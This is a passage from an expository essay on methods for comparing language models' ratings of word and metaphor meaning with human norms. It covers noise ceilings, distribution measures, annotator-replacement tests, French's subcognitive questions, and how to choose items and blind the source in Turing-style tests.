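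Two recent studies of metaphors show how much the results depend on the scale and the choice of items. In *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026) had eight models rate 300 two-word English metaphors, such as "sharp mind" and "early bird". They ran each model three times, averaged its ratings, and compared the averages with norms from 164 native speakers. The ceilings in this table are the square roots of the reliabilities they report for the human averages, and are approximate because the correlations are between ranks.

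| Scale | Reliability of human averages | Ceiling | Correlations of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (in a sentence) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Metaphoricity (figurative or literal) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Concreteness | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Aptness (in a sentence) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Constituency (which word is figurative) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.05 to 0.81 |

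People agree least about aptness, which is how well the figurative word captures something about the other word. But their disagreement explains little of the models' poor results, because even the best model reached only about half the ceiling.

Pissani and colleagues suggest that models do well on familiarity and metaphoricity because these depend on which words occur together, and do worse where they have to relate one word's meaning to the other's. The results for constituency don't fit this explanation very well. Constituency supposedly requires relating the two words, yet four of the eight models scored about 0.8 on it, higher than any model did on familiarity. Two others scored close to zero, so the models seem to differ greatly in whether they can do this task at all.

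*Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of 687 metaphors in Italian and English with ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For the comprehensibility of English metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", the models' correlations with human ratings were 0.69 to 0.79. For literal and nonsensical sentences, they were above 0.96. An experimenter could therefore raise a model's correlation considerably by adding items that are obviously fine or absurd. For familiarity, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.64 in English and only 0.20 in Italian.

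The errors also followed a pattern that may not show up in a correlation. People rated well-worn metaphors as highly familiar, but the models rated them lower. Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that the models distinguish too sharply between figurative and literal language. The models also did somewhat worse on metaphors that appeal to the body or the senses.

Mangiaterra and colleagues calculated these ratings from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, whereas a judge would see a single answer. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to a 3 and 0.037 to a 1, which produced a weighted average of 2.158.

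Both studies also reran earlier analyses of how people process metaphors, with the models' ratings in place of the human ones. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were almost as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people decided that a metaphor made sense. In an experiment with 24 of Pissani and colleagues' metaphors, people made fewer errors when the metaphor was more apt, but the ratings from only one of the eight models reproduced this effect. With so few metaphors, chance could easily have hidden it.

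### How many people a model's ratings are worth

A correlation of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, proposed a more intuitive measure, the "number needed to beat". This is the number of people whose ratings an experimenter must average to match the norms more closely than the model does.

Trott recruited new participants to rate the same items as GPT-4 on four scales. He drew random groups of increasing size, starting with one person, averaged each group's ratings, and correlated the averages with the published norms. The "number needed to beat" is the smallest group size at which the human averages correlated significantly better with the norms than GPT-4's ratings did.

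| What participants rated | Items | GPT-4's correlation with the norms | Average person's correlation | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of a word's meanings in two sentences | 672 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 871 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity (how far a word sounds like its meaning) | 800 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 or 8 |
| Valence | 871 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

GPT-4's correlation was lowest for iconicity, yet it took more people to beat it there than for relatedness or concreteness, because individuals' ratings of iconicity are so noisy. The number needed to beat depends on how unreliable single people are as well as how good the model is.

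The Spearman-Brown formula shows why. In the invented example above, the model correlated with the norms at 0.85. Averages over ten people would correlate with them at about 0.84 and averages over eleven at about 0.85, just enough to exceed the model's correlation. If individuals agreed more closely with one another, fewer people would be needed, even if the model's ratings stayed the same.

Some of Trott's figures depend on the choice of statistic. The table uses rank correlations. With ordinary (Pearson) correlations, a single person did as well as GPT-4 on relatedness, and no group of people beat it on valence. Iconicity has two figures because one comes from testing the difference between the correlations and the other from testing their ratio. The figure of 11 for valence also rests on little data. After exclusions, Trott had 142 people for 17 separate word lists, about eight per list,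 so only lists with unusually many raters could supply a group of 11.

A higher number is better for someone who needs norms. Trott also found that adding GPT-4's ratings to those of a few people brought the averages closer to the norms, so the model can be useful even if it doesn't resemble any of those people. If being human-like means resembling one person, the ideal number is close to 1. By that standard GPT-4 was most human-like on relatedness and least on valence, whereas a researcher deciding where to substitute it for people would rank the tasks in the opposite order.

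### Comparing the structure of meanings

Representational similarity analysis compares how two sources relate the items in a set. The experimenter asks each source to rate how similar every pair of words is, converts the ratings into a table of dissimilarities with a row and a column for each word, and correlates the entries of the two tables. The correlation usually uses ranks, so it doesn't matter if one source gives higher numbers throughout. The method also works with pictures or recordings of brain activity.

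With four words there are six pairs. In this invented example, 0 means identical and 10 means unrelated:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| cow, goat | 1 | 1 |
| ear, phone | 4 | 3 |
| cow, ear | 5 | 9 |
| goat, ear | 6 | 10 |
| cow, phone | 9 | 7 |
| goat, phone | 10 | 8 |

Human and model judgments both place the animals closest together and the ear next to the phone, but only people judge an ear to be more like an animal than a phone is. The rank correlation between the two sets of judgments is 0.54.

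Ogg, Bose and colleagues followed this plan in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (June 2026). They used 67 words for people, animals, natural things and man-made objects, which form 2,211 distinct pairs. Eight people had rated all the pairs for an earlier study. For each model, Ogg and colleagues simulated 24 participants by giving the model a name such as "Ms. Olson" at the start of each run, then averaged the simulated participants' ratings.

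GPT-5-mini's average table correlated at 0.776 with the human one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.765. The larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.706 and the much older GPT-3.5 scored 0.456. GPT-3.5 did worse than GloVe (0.643), which predates large language models and represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. Almost all the models were closer to people on pairs within a category, such as "cow" and "goat", than on pairs from different categories. For GPT-5-mini, the correlation was 0.859 within categories and 0.626 across them.

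The simulated participants were far too similar to one another. Ogg and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ratings. It was 0.49 for the eight people and about 0.95 for GPT-5-mini's 24 simulated participants. A few models had a spread closer to people's, but their averages were less like the human average. Raising the temperature of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed how much their runs differed but barely affected their correlation with people.

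Ogg and colleagues note that the best models' correlations with the human average exceeded those between any two people, which ranged from 0.363 to 0.654. That comparison favors the models, because averaging over eight people removes much of the noise that lowers the correlation between two individuals. A fairer benchmark is each person's correlation with the average of the other seven, which should be about 0.66 given the median correlation of about 0.50 between two people. The highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with the eight-person average is about 0.94. By this estimate, GPT-5-mini was closer to the human average than a typical person is, but well short of a perfect match. Eight people are also too few to show much about the range of human opinion.

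A single simulated participant looks much less unusual when compared with a single real person. The best match, between a run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one of the eight people, was 0.649, which is within the range of matches between people.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

All the methods so far begin by averaging answers or treat the variation between them as noise. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), short for "humanlikeness benchmark", instead compares the full set of human answers to each question with the full set of a model's answers. Its ten language experiments range from guessing whether an invented name belongs to a man or a woman to drawing inferences from a short passage. Of the 2,205 people who took part, 1,905 gave usable data. Each of 20 models answered every question 100 times.

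For each question, let P be the proportions of people who gave each answer, Q the model's proportions, and M the average of the two. The score is

score = 1 − ½ × [KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)], where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sources' answer proportions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the sources never give the same answer. Duan and colleagues average the scores over the questions in each experiment and then over the ten experiments.

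In the earlier "hen party" example, the two means matched exactly but the score is only 0.38, so this method detects a difference that comparing the means misses.

Scores near 1 are harder to interpret. One of the ten experiments tested whether people favour a meaning they have just encountered. After a sentence that used an ambiguous word such as "post" in the sense of a job, 20% of people gave a job-related association, compared with 52% for Llama-3.1-70B. If these were the proportions for a single question, the score would still be 0.92, even though the model gave the job meaning more than twice as often.

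The formula also treats the answers as unordered categories. If everyone rates a phrase 4 and the model always rates it 3, the score is 0, the same as if the model had rated it 0. For rating scales, a measure that accounts for the distance between ratings would make more sense. Chance also lowers the score, because two groups drawn from the same population rarely give exactly the same proportions of each answer. Some of the HLB experiments had only about 24 human answers per question, so even a perfect model would score below 1 on them. Comparing one half of the people with the other half would give an estimate of this shortfall.

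Newer models did not reliably score higher. Duan and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A version of Mistral's 7B model scored lower than its predecessor, but Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than Llama-3-70B.

A model that exaggerates a human effect can count as human-like on one measure and very unlike people on another. Duan and colleagues took their experiments from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which tested only whether a model showed the same effect as people, in the same direction. By that standard ChatGPT matched people in 10 of 12 experiments, and Vicuna, a smaller open model, in 7. One of the matches was the experiment with words like "post", in which ChatGPT gave the recently encountered meaning 53% of the time, compared with 38% when the earlier sentence had used a synonym. In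 the HLB, the same experiment was the least human-like of the ten. People's answers changed by only 2 percentage points between the two conditions (20% and 18%), while Llama-3.1-70B's changed by 14.

### The Two Word Test as a numerical test

The Two Word Test checks whether a model's rating of each phrase could plausibly have come from a person. Its human ratings come from *Noun–noun combination* (Graves, Binder and Seidenberg, 2012), which covers 2,160 noun pairs. Riccardi and Desai kept 1,768 of these and dropped the 392 with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, on the grounds that people found them ambiguous.

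For each phrase they used the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings to generate 10,000 simulated responses, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 4. They then calculated

t = (model's rating − human mean) / [human standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)]

where n is the number of responses. A failure is a rating with less than a 5% probability of coming from the human distribution. In April 2023, GPT-4 failed on 23.4% of the phrases, Bard on 42.7% and GPT-3.5 on 49.3%. On the 868 phrases that people agreed about most, Bard and GPT-3.5 did even worse (57.9% and 62.4%), while GPT-4 hardly changed.

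The models might have been bad at using a numerical scale, so Riccardi and Desai also asked them to label each phrase "makes sense" or "nonsense". GPT-3.5 accepted too many nonsense phrases, and Bard rejected too many sensible ones. GPT-4 did much better, mostly because it recognised nonsense, but it still did worse than people.

Under this definition of failure, a model can fail for giving an answer that one person in ten gave. If 90% of people rate a phrase 4 and 10% rate it 3, the mean is 3.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a rating of 3 is three standard deviations below the mean and fails. This happens because the calculation assumes a bell curve, which whole-number ratings near the end of a scale don't follow. When people disagree widely about a phrase, almost any rating passes. Riccardi and Desai partly guarded against these problems by putting 1,000 simulated people through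 the same test. All three models failed far more often than the simulated people did, and GPT-3.5 and Bard came closer to random guessing than to people.

Riccardi and Desai dropped the ambiguous phrases, which made it easier to say what counts as an error. But this also removed the phrases on which human ratings vary most or people most often hesitate. A test of human-likeness should probably include those phrases.

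### Could the model take one person's place?

The "alternative annotator test" is used to decide whether a researcher could reasonably use a model instead of one more human rater. In Calderon, Reichart and Dror's version (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025), the experimenter leaves out one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model's judgment or that rater's is closer to the other raters' judgments. The model beats that rater if it is at least as close on significantly more items than the rater is, after a small allowance in the model's favor for being cheaper. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

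In one of the ten datasets, eight people chose which of 16 types of relation linked each pair of associated words, and any two people agreed only a third of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each won against four of the eight, which was just enough to pass. The two models chose the most common human answer for fewer than 40% of the pairs, but the question was so open that this was enough to rival a person.

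Calderon and colleagues prove that a model does best on this test by always giving the majority answer or, for numerical ratings, the mean. This makes it a poor test of human-likeness, because a model can beat every person with a rating that none of them gave. Suppose four people rate a phrase 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the model rates it 2. Whichever person the experimenter leaves out, the model's rating is closer to the other three ratings than that person's is (a typical distance of 2.0, against about 3.3).

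Omar, Dror and colleagues published a successor that tests newer models, *AltRA-Test*, in November 2026. It repeatedly draws three human answers to each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates how well the three agree. The model passes if the data support the conclusion that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 20 datasets on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and image labelling, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of the 17 it attempted.

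In 49 of those 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model's answer than without it. This is an advantage when labelling data but a warning about human-likeness, because it suggests that the model is more typical than a typical person. Omar and colleagues recognise this and propose a stricter version for researchers who care about the variety of human opinion, in which a model also fails if it makes the answers agree too well.

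### What a panel would have to add

These calculations set a high standard for a panel of psychologists. GPT-4's correlation with the norms was higher than that of about 70% of Trott's participants for concreteness, and about 80% for valence. Suppose a simple program received two sheets of ratings, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, and always picked the sheet closer to the norms as the machine's. It would be right about 70% of the time for concreteness and 80% for valence, so psychologists who were right 65% of the time on the same sheets would do worse than the program.

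But the program needs norms for the phrases, which judges do not. It would also be easy to fool, because a developer could add random variation to a model's ratings until they were no closer to the average than a person's. A judge might still identify the model by where its ratings depart from the norms. A volunteer may rate "goat" as unusually pleasant because she grew up on a farm, misread one word in forty, or stop using the ends of the scale once she is bored. A psychologist who has read many such sheets might recognise departures with causes like these and find random ones strange. The written explanations, which none of the formulas uses, could help the psychologist do this.

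Each formula also detects only the differences its designer thought to measure. The people in Ogg and colleagues' study rated eyes, ears and fingers as similar to most animals, and the models mostly did not. This difference appears as a band in the plotted tables of ratings, but it cannot be inferred from a correlation of 0.776. Experts who look through raw answers may notice other such patterns. If they can describe these patterns, experimenters can measure them and check whether they hold for new phrases.

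## Which questions about meaning could reveal a machine

Judges can only detect differences that the questions bring out. If all forty phrases were as easy as "computer programmer" and "goat sky", people and models would give much the same ratings, and even a perfect judge would have to guess. The psychologist Robert French looked for questions that no machine could answer as people do. He set out this idea in *Subcognitive Probing* (1988) and developed it in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) and *Peeking behind the screen* (2000).

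### Questions that draw on a human life

French called a question "subcognitive" if its answer reveals something about the unconscious associations between a person's concepts. Some of the evidence for these associations comes from associative priming experiments, in which volunteers typically see strings of letters and decide as fast as they can whether each is a word. They recognise "butter" faster just after "bread" than just after "dog". French proposed giving this task to both players in Turing's game and comparing their recognition times with other people's. That wouldn't work with written answer sheets, which don't record times, and a model's speed depends mostly on the computers that run it.

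Rating questions can test the same associations without timing the answers. In French's best-known example, people rate the invented name "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, a glamorous film star, or an accountant in a film with W. C. Fields, an American comedian of the 1930s. French thought it suited the teddy bear, because it brings to mind "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but would be awful for the film star. People can also rate one thing as an example of another on a scale from 0 to 10. French suggested about 4 for dry leaves as hiding places. No dictionary mentions that children hide in piles of leaves, but most people see the connection at once. He argued that a machine would need a vast number of such associations, each with the right strength, and could acquire them only by living much as people do.

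French's interrogator asks other people the questions beforehand, compares both players' answers with theirs, and names the player whose answers are closer as the human. In French's 1988 version, the interrogator uses a single assistant's answers. In the 1990 version, she polls a group on 50 to 100 questions and averages their answers, and in the 2000 version she polls a large random sample of the human player's population.

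The interrogator only compares numbers and never has to decide how human an answer looks. On valence, GPT-4 was closer to the norms than most of Trott's participants were, so this interrogator would usually have mistaken it for the human. French expected a machine's answers to be further from the average than a person's and did not consider that they might be closer.

### Turney's answers from web pages

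Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed with French that Turing's game was too strict a test of intelligence, but not that a machine needs a body to answer these questions. He thought that much of what people know from experience can be recovered from what they write. His program measured the association between two expressions, x and y, by their pointwise mutual information:

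PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that the two occur together. The result is zero if they occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. When comparing several y's with the same x, Turney could leave out the logarithm and P(x), since neither affects the order. That left

score(y) = P(x, y) / P(y) = P(x | y)

He estimated this with AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages. For most questions, he divided the number of pages where x appeared within ten words of y by the number of pages with y.

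For "Flugly", Turney searched for pages that contained both a word beginning with "Flu" and a context word from the question, such as "glamorous".

| Flugly as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All matching pages | Score | Rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

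He had decided beforehand that the lowest score would become a 1 and the highest a 10, with the others scaled in proportion. The order agrees with French's, although French thought the name worked perfectly for the accountant. The only page for the actress was about a milk advertisement and contained the word "Fluid". Many of the teddy bear pages presumably contained "Fluffy", a word French said the name brings to mind.

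Coconut shells got a 10 as musical instruments, radios a 4 and banana peels a 1. Among smells, newly cut grass and freshly baked bread got a 10, the ocean a 7, and a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor a 5. An informal survey suggested that these answers were human-like, and Turney reported that French seemed to agree. But some ratings were based on very few pages, five for coconut shells and one for cut grass. The program found nothing for the towel and the corridor, so it gave them the 5 that Turney had chosen as the default. He also turned each question into a search by hand, but allowed himself only one attempt per question so that he couldn't keep adjusting the search until the answer looked right.

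### Whether French's rejoinder succeeds

In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) tried Turney's method on new questions. They asked 26 undergraduates in Oregon to rate lawyers as sharks, telephones, kangaroos and other things. The students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program gave its lowest ratings to slimeballs (1.06) and bastards (1.15), about the same as kangaroos (1.17). French and Labiouse then had it rate 20 first names, ten male and ten female, as names for a father and as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99, and "John" ranked first in both.

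These results show that Turney's program fails, but they don't show that text lacks the information. Knowing that fathers are men doesn't require a body, and French and Labiouse acknowledge that a programmer could have supplied this fact. The program failed because it only counted how often words occur near each other, and "mother" often appears near "father".

Their more interesting example is the banana split as medicine. "Banana split" and "medicine" rarely appear together on a web page, but people can make sense of the comparison because they remember getting ice cream after having their tonsils out. This is a problem for a program that counts pairs of words, but much less so for a language model, which can combine what it has learned about ice cream after operations with what it has learned about banana splits, even if no page mentions both.

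French and Labiouse also argued that an interrogator could unmask even a better program by trying her questions on it in advance and dropping those it answered as people do. This is a sensible way to expose a particular program, but a poor way to measure human-likeness. Suppose a model gives normal human answers to 360 of 400 questions. If the interrogator keeps only the other 40, the model will look completely unlike people. A human volunteer would look just as strange if judged only on the questions she had answered unusually. Experimenters who only want to know whether a difference exists can search for weaknesses this way, provided they confirm the difference on new questions of the same kind. To measure the size of the difference, they need a fair sample of questions.

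French later conceded in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012) that a machine with enough recorded human experience, and the means to analyse it, might answer subcognitive questions and even pass Turing's test. But in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), he still expected any machine to fail on obscure facts about human bodies for the foreseeable future, and he recommended giving up the test.

In French's favourite example, a person puts their palms together, folds down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and tries to separate each of the other pairs of fingers in turn. The ring fingers won't separate. A person finds this out by trying, but in 2000 a machine without hands would have had to work it out from anatomy. French published the answer that year, so a model may now have read it. It may also have read the answer to his question about "Flugly".

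### Ratings of the senses and the body

More recent studies have tested a narrower version of French's claim, that models fall short where meaning depends on the senses and the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two published sets. The Glasgow norms cover general properties such as concreteness, size and how arousing a word is. For the Lancaster norms, people rated how much they experience each word's meaning through six senses, including interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), and through actions of five parts of the body.

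Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings with one another, then each model's ratings with each person's. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model's correlations with people were lower than the correlations between people.

| Model | General properties (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Body parts (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
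| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The decline from left to right supports French, at least for the models of 2023, but the first column does not, because GPT-4's ratings of valence and concreteness were closer to a typical person's than another person's were. French's interrogator of 1988, who had only her assistant's answers to go by, would therefore have tended to mistake GPT-4 for the human on those scales.

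GPT-4's weaknesses were also less uniform than the contrast between body and language suggests. It did as well as a person on touch, vision and actions of the hand and arm. Its largest shortfall by far was on hearing, with smaller ones on smell, the torso, the mouth and the legs. A test writer who assumed that any question about the senses would expose the model could easily have chosen ones it handled as well as a person.

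Part of the gap may come from the instructions. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much "you" experience a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body. So the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience it, while the people had rated their own experience. For the body-part ratings, people had also seen a picture of each part, while the models got a verbal description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), another comparison of models with the same norms, left out the body-part ratings for this reason. The pictures make the last column of the table harder to interpret, but they can't explain the shortfall on hearing.

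It is also unclear how far these results apply to newer models. Xu and colleagues collected their GPT ratings in May and June 2023, and report that the later DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Before fine-tuning, its ratings of how much people experience words through vision correlated at −0.08 with human ratings. GPT-4o-mini can process images, so training on images evidently doesn't guarantee human-like ratings of vision.

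Wu and colleagues then trained the model on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572. Training raised the correlation between how the model and people arranged the words across all 11 scales from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead of English ones raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned something more general than a list of English ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings of body parts also improved.

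This weakens French's argument. He had accepted that a programmer could supply some of the associations, but thought there were too many possible questions for that to help. Here human ratings of 2,358 English words were enough to improve the model's answers about other words and in another language. However, when Wu and colleagues trained the model on a question-and-answer version of the task, its ratings barely improved. If that is typical, training a model to give human-like ratings may not make it any more human-like on differently worded questions.

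The body still seems a good subject for questions, because Ogg and colleagues found in June 2026 that people and models differed over body parts and animals. But the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in any of these studies, and they may differ from people on other subjects.

### Similarity of colours, sounds and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes. Four of the six "modalities" are kinds of sound. The models received only text descriptions, such as the frequency of a tone or the code that web pages use for a colour. Marjieh and colleagues averaged ten ratings per pair and compared the averages with human data.

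| What the models compared | Best model | Correlation with human data | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 | New |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | Previously published |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 | Previously published |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 | New |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | Previously published |
| Timbre (the sound of different instruments) | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | Previously published |

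The new data are the most informative because the models cannot have memorised them. Marjieh and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with people, which is fair for pitch but generous for consonants. They put the reliability of the human averages at 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, which implies noise ceilings of about 0.97 and 0.79. GPT-4 reached about 94% of the ceiling for pitch but only about 72% for consonants.

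Marjieh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could have done well on pitch by looking up each frequency in a memorized table of musical notes. They shifted the frequencies slightly so that none matched a note, and GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.95, which makes that explanation unlikely. GPT-4 could still have used arithmetic, since people hear two tones as similar if their frequencies are close or if one is double the other (an octave apart).

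The evidence conflicts on whether training on images helps. In one study, GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour. But Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on scales related to vision. Neither study can settle the question, because GPT-4 differs from the earlier models in many other ways.

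GPT-4's explanations might have revealed it as a machine more easily than its ratings. It mentioned "articulation" in 78% of its explanations for consonants and "fricative" in 51%. Presumably, few of the online workers who rated the consonants would have used such terms. A judge might well also notice how often GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as a colour name. When Marjieh and colleagues asked for the best of 15 names for each of 330 colours, "turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent choice for 46 colours but people's for only 15.

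### Choosing the items

A good item is one on which people largely agree. French relied on this too, since his interrogator needs people from the same culture to answer in similar ways. It matters even more for psychologists, who know how people answer but not necessarily how a given model does. If two distributions of answers, p for people and q for the model, are equally likely to have produced an answer, the highest possible rate of correct guesses is

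best accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Suppose people's ratings of a phrase are spread evenly from 0 to 4, while a model always answers 2. The formula gives 90% accuracy, but only for a judge who knows that the model always answers 2. To anyone else, a 2 looks ordinary. But if nearly everyone rates another phrase 0 and the model rates it 3, a psychologist can tell that the 3 is unusual without knowing anything about the model.

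Experimenters can measure agreement in a pilot study with different people from the same population as the comparison sample. Volunteers today would probably disagree about "Flugly" as an accountant's name in a W. C. Fields film, because many will never have seen his films. A few divisive items are still worth including, because experimenters can compare the spread of answers numerically and because a person's answers to related items should fit together.

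A question that people agree on can't reveal a machine if any competent model would give the same answer. In the Lancaster norms, for example, most words score below 1 out of 5 for taste and smell, and people may agree that "justice" has no taste, but so will a competent model. The question also has to depend on something that people know but seldom write down. French gave an example in 2000: does holding a mouthful of Coca-Cola feel more like having cold water poured over your head, a slap on the backside, your foot waking up after being asleep, or a mouthful of cold soup? Everyone he asked chose the foot. That question is now in print and may be in models' training data, but experimenters can write others, such as whether pulling on a wet sock is more like closing an overfull suitcase or peeling an orange. They would need a pilot to find out whether people agree on the answer. If they also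 want to check that a question is difficult for models, they should use a different model from the one they plan to test, so that they don't select questions for that model's individual mistakes.

The items should also be new. The Lancaster norms alone cover 39,707 English words, and anyone can use them as training data. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) used more than 34,000 of those words to build a program that predicts the ratings from the numbers language models use to represent words. A model that matches people on published items may have judged them as people do, memorised the ratings, or learned from similar ratings. Xu and colleagues checked their results against further norms, but those were public too. Memorisation is less of a worry when a model does badly, since it would have improved the model's results.

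Experimenters can easily make many new items by inventing names or pairing unrelated things, as French suggested. They need to collect the human ratings privately, turn off the model's web access, and publish nothing until the test is over. They can also adapt Marjieh and colleagues' check by changing an old item slightly, for instance by asking about wet leaves as hiding places instead of dry ones, and collecting new human ratings. If people's ratings change and the model's do not, the model may be repeating a memorized answer.

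Finally, people and models should receive the same instructions and material. Marjieh and colleagues gave the models three example pairs with the human ratings, while the people heard the actual sounds. That was reasonable for finding out how much a model can learn about perception from text, but it would be unsuitable for a blind test, because any difference in the answers could come from the difference in what people and models were given. Most people could not judge the similarity of two tones from their frequencies in hertz, so a written test would have to leave out pitch, even though GPT-4 did best on it.

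Questions about personal experience are harder to put to models and volunteers on equal terms. If the instructions say "you", a model may reply that it has no body, which identifies the source without showing how human-like its judgments are. Discarding such replies would leave only the sheets on which the model answered as if it had a body. The experimenters could ask both sources how much *people* experience a flower by smelling it. The instructions would then be identical, but the volunteers would be estimating what other people experience and might leave out what is particular to their own experience. Questions like the one about Coca-Cola avoid most of this difficulty because they are about what something feels like and don't specify who feels it.

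## How to hide the source, and how to check that it stayed hidden

Names and time stamps are easy to remove from the sheets, but other clues to the source, such as typing errors and length, are part of the answers themselves, and some are hard to separate from the judgments. A spelling mistake in the explanation of a rating of 1 for "cake apple" doesn't change the judgment, but a person who gives three reasons instead of one may have judged the phrase differently.

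### Marks that identify a source

| Mark | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanations | Set the same word limit for people and model | Some reasons behind the ratings disappear |
| Typing errors | Run everyone's text through the same spelling checker | The checker may pick a word the writer didn't mean, and signs of haste disappear |
| Tone, including greetings and "I" | Ask for explanations in a fixed form, such as "It makes sense because ..." | People can't mention the experience their rating came from |
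| Use of the rating scale | Give an example for every point, or convert each sheet's ratings to ranks | Ranks hide how large a difference the source saw between two phrases |
| Unusually consistent answers | Show each judge only one sheet per model | Judges can't notice that the model's sheets barely differ |

Changing the instructions is usually better than editing the answers. If people and the model both have to explain a rating in at most twenty words, nobody has to decide later which reasons to cut. The result then applies only to short explanations, not to the careful paragraph the model would otherwise have written.

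The last two rows of the table concern the ratings themselves, so the remedies need more caution. Riccardi and Desai's models stopped avoiding ratings of 1 and 3 once the instructions included examples of them, which suggests that the avoidance came more from the instructions than from the phrases. But converting ratings to ranks would also hide a difference in judgment that judges should see. If a model rated nonsense as almost as meaningful as plain English but still put the phrases in the right order, the ranks would not show the problem.

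Consistency is mostly a problem when a judge sees several sheets from one model. In Ogg and colleagues' study, any one of GPT-5-mini's 24 simulated participants might have looked ordinary, but a judge who read five would probably have noticed that they were nearly identical. Limiting each judge to one sheet removes this clue, but the experimenters then need more judges and have to compare the spread of answers numerically.

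Medical researchers have faced the same trade-off. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) had cardiologists review measurements of heart function without knowing whether an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound imaging) had made them. The system could have traced the heart's main pumping chamber in every frame of the video, but the cardiologists saw its tracing for only one heartbeat because a full tracing would have revealed the source. They substantially changed 16.8% of the system's measurements and 27.2% of the sonographers', so the system did well despite the restriction, but the trial did not test everything it could do.

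### Disguising a model's answers

In their moral Turing test, Garcia and colleagues disguised a model's answers and measured how much harder they became to detect. They used 60 scenarios from earlier research. Some involve no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others are "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) answered yes or no to each scenario and justified the answer. Each model did this 30 times, at a temperature of 0.7.

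Garcia and colleagues made two sets of answers, each combining the people's answers with one model's. In early 2024, they showed each set to about 77 new participants, mostly in Britain, who read 45 or 46 answers each. For every answer, participants said whether a person or an AI had written it and whether they agreed with the decision and the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess about the source. They guessed right 64% of the time in the davinci-002 set and 71% in the davinci-003 set, so the newer model was apparently easier to spot. Both models tended to repeat the question's wording ("it is not appropriate to ..."), and davinci-003 was more long-winded.

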